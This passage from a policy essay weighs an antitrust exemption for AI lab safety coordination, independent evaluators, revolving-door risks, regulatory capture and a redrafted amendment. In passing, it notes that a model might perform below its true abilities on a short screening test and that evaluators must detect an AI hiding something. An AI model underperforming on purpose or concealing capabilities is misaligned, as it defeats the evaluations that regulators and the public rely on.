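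Several experts suggested that companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert preferred guidance to a new law because an agency can easily change its guidance as the technology changes, but for the same reason companies cannot fully rely on it. Subscribers could still sue a company that had a letter, although the company could show the letter to the court.

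Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller is a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, a large firm that advises businesses. Felstead (2025) is less confident, arguing in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety testing.

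Hanley and Rao think the exemption is a ruse, but they do not want to end safety talks. They propose structuring the talks differently until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Without any new law, companies could take precautions such as inviting government officials, publishing the agenda, and having an antitrust lawyer stop anyone who mentions prices or release dates. But those limits would make it difficult to negotiate a slower pace, since a promise to slow down is largely a promise about when to train and release models.

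An exemption therefore adds little for research and shared warnings, and most for binding limits on speed. But Congress could impose such limits itself, as Amodei proposed in November. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but considers it the least likely in the near term. A bipartisan bill would go part of the way by requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A law also gives the final decision to officials whom voters can remove, which removes one source of private gain without making anyone less safe. The main drawback is that laws take time to pass. If a dangerous model appeared next month, an existing narrow exemption would be more useful than a better law still under debate.

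### Provisions that reduce the private gain

Legislators can make a safety rule less profitable for its supporters in several ways, and most of them reduce safety a little too.

A size threshold protects small developers from fixed costs, but it leaves their models unchecked. Congress could reduce that risk by basing the threshold on what a model can do. For example, every developer could pay $50,000 for a short screening test, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would need the $10 million audit. The cost of the audit could still put a small developer with a dangerous model out of business, and a model might perform below its actual abilities on a short test.

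An expiry date stops companies from keeping an advantage after the reason for it has gone. Schiff and Banks took some of the definitions in their amendment from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about computer threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress set that law to expire on 30 September 2025, but the amendment has no expiry date. However, a rule with an expiry date may lapse while people still need it. Congress let the 2015 law lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 because of a dispute over government funding unrelated to cybersecurity.

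#### Independent evaluators

Evaluators are more reliable when somebody other than the company chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

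For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also rechecked some of the readings, and later paid the auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid.

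Government appointment can reduce safety if the appointed evaluators know less than the ones a company would have hired. Measuring dust is much easier than finding out whether an AI model is hiding something. A central fund would have to pay enough to attract people who could otherwise work at a lab.

A central fund would not resolve Karpf's objection about pay, because an evaluator who hopes for a better-paid job at a lab may still avoid offending it. METR's refusal to take payment for evaluations does not resolve the objection either, nor does Amodei's proposal that the government license evaluators.

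Research on other professions suggests that Karpf is right to worry, but that the problem depends on where people go next. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit-rating analysts who went to work for a company they had rated tended to inflate its rating shortly before they moved. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending companies against the commission had generally been tougher than other lawyers there. A law firm may want a lawyer who has proved effective in government, whereas a company being rated would prefer a lenient analyst.

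A rule could therefore ban evaluators from working for a lab for two years after evaluating it, but let them join other evaluators or a university. Higher pay would make the ban easier to accept. If 200 evaluators each earned $400,000, the entry-level pay that Anthropic advertises, their salaries would total $80 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the revenue of one company that takes in $20 billion. The ban would still reduce safety to some extent, because some good candidates would refuse the job.

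#### Records, state law and liability

If companies discuss safety together, a public record lets customers and competitors see whether the discussion has moved on to prices or markets. But a full record could reveal how to make a model dangerous, and people may be less frank about their mistakes when they know reporters will read what they say. The government could immediately publish who attended and what they agreed, and keep technical details secret for longer. An inspector who had no part in the talks could check that officials were withholding only what they needed to.

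If state laws and lawsuits remain in force, a company can't use a weak federal rule to avoid them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise in which federal law would override state AI laws for three years. The time limit reduces what companies gain, but three years is a long time in AI, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced models. However, leaving state law alone may require a company to spend time satisfying several regulators who ask for the same information in different forms.

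Liability gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum, but it can also discourage them from sharing bad news that a plaintiff might use against them. Congress could stop plaintiffs from using a safety report as evidence while still letting them sue over the harm. The plaintiffs would have to prove their case by other means, which might be difficult if the company held most of the evidence.

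In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that the proposed safeguards are not enough to prevent the capture of AI safety regulation. One difficulty is that officials have to run the safeguards, by appointing the evaluators, deciding what to keep secret and renewing an expiring law. Companies can lobby these officials, who may also depend on the companies for technical knowledge.

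An imperfect safeguard can still be worth having, because the alternative is often the same rule without it, or no rule. Suppose a well-run law would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, while a captured one would prevent only $40 billion and cost customers $15 billion in higher prices. The captured law would still be $25 billion better than no law. If capture reduced the benefit to $10 billion, the public would be better off without the law. Metcalf's argument is therefore strongest against rules that would do little for safety once companies have influenced them.

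### Redrafting the exemption

The Schiff–Banks amendment is a useful example because parts of it are already strict. A company using the exemption as a defence would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an anticompetitive agreement. Neither senator would obviously profit from the exemption, but the companies could exploit several gaps. The table compares the July text with a more neutral version.

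| Issue | July amendment | More neutral version | Possible cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a joint delay | Companies notify the attorney general beforehand | Officials must approve it within 14 days, but companies can act at once in an emergency | Officials may reject a delay that was necessary |
| What companies may limit | Release, use, training, testing and evaluation | Release, use and training of their own models, but not safety tests | Some tests may themselves be dangerous |
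| Ban on price-fixing and boycotts | Explicit only for information sharing | Covers joint delays too | Companies could not jointly refuse to serve a reckless developer |
| Public information | Notices stay secret | Officials publish the participants, reason and length, but not dangerous details | Attackers may learn that a weakness exists |
| Duration | No expiry date | Each delay ends after 90 days unless officials renew it, and the exemption ends after three years | Protection may end too early |
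| Money the companies gain from a delay | They keep it | They pay it into a fund for independent evaluators | Fewer companies may take part |

The third row matters because the amendment explicitly rules out price-fixing and boycotts when companies share information, but not when they coordinate delays. A court might well refuse to excuse a boycott anyway, since the companies would have to prove that they had acted for safety. Still, it would be easier for Congress to extend the rule to coordinated delays than for a small developer to spend years in court establishing whether a boycott is excused.

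The measure in the last row removes the labs' financial gain from the delay itself. Suppose several labs delay their next models by 90 days. Each saves $1 billion on training and earns an extra $500 million by selling its current model for longer, but loses $300 million to competitors that keep working. Each lab is then $1.2 billion better off, even if it cares nothing about safety. If it has to pay that $1.2 billion into the fund, it gains nothing financially. The delay still lasts 90 days, and the evaluators have money that no single lab controls.

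A lab that asked for the exemption out of concern about safety should still want it on those terms, while a lab that wanted the $1.2 billion would have no reason to use it. A legislator could learn more by asking for $1.5 billion, since a lab would then have to give up $300 million to take part. But a sincere lab might refuse if it needed the money to keep up with its competitors, and there would be no delay. If the aim is to slow down a dangerous technology rather than to find out who is sincere, a payment that leaves the labs with no gain or loss is the better choice.

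Officials would have to estimate the gain from the labs' own figures, and each lab would have a reason to understate its savings. If each lab gained $1.2 billion and officials charged it $900 million, it would keep $300 million. That might be an acceptable price for a delay that reduced the danger. If officials charged too much, the labs could decline to take part, because the exemption only permits a delay. Congress would have to pass a law requiring a delay to be sure of getting one.
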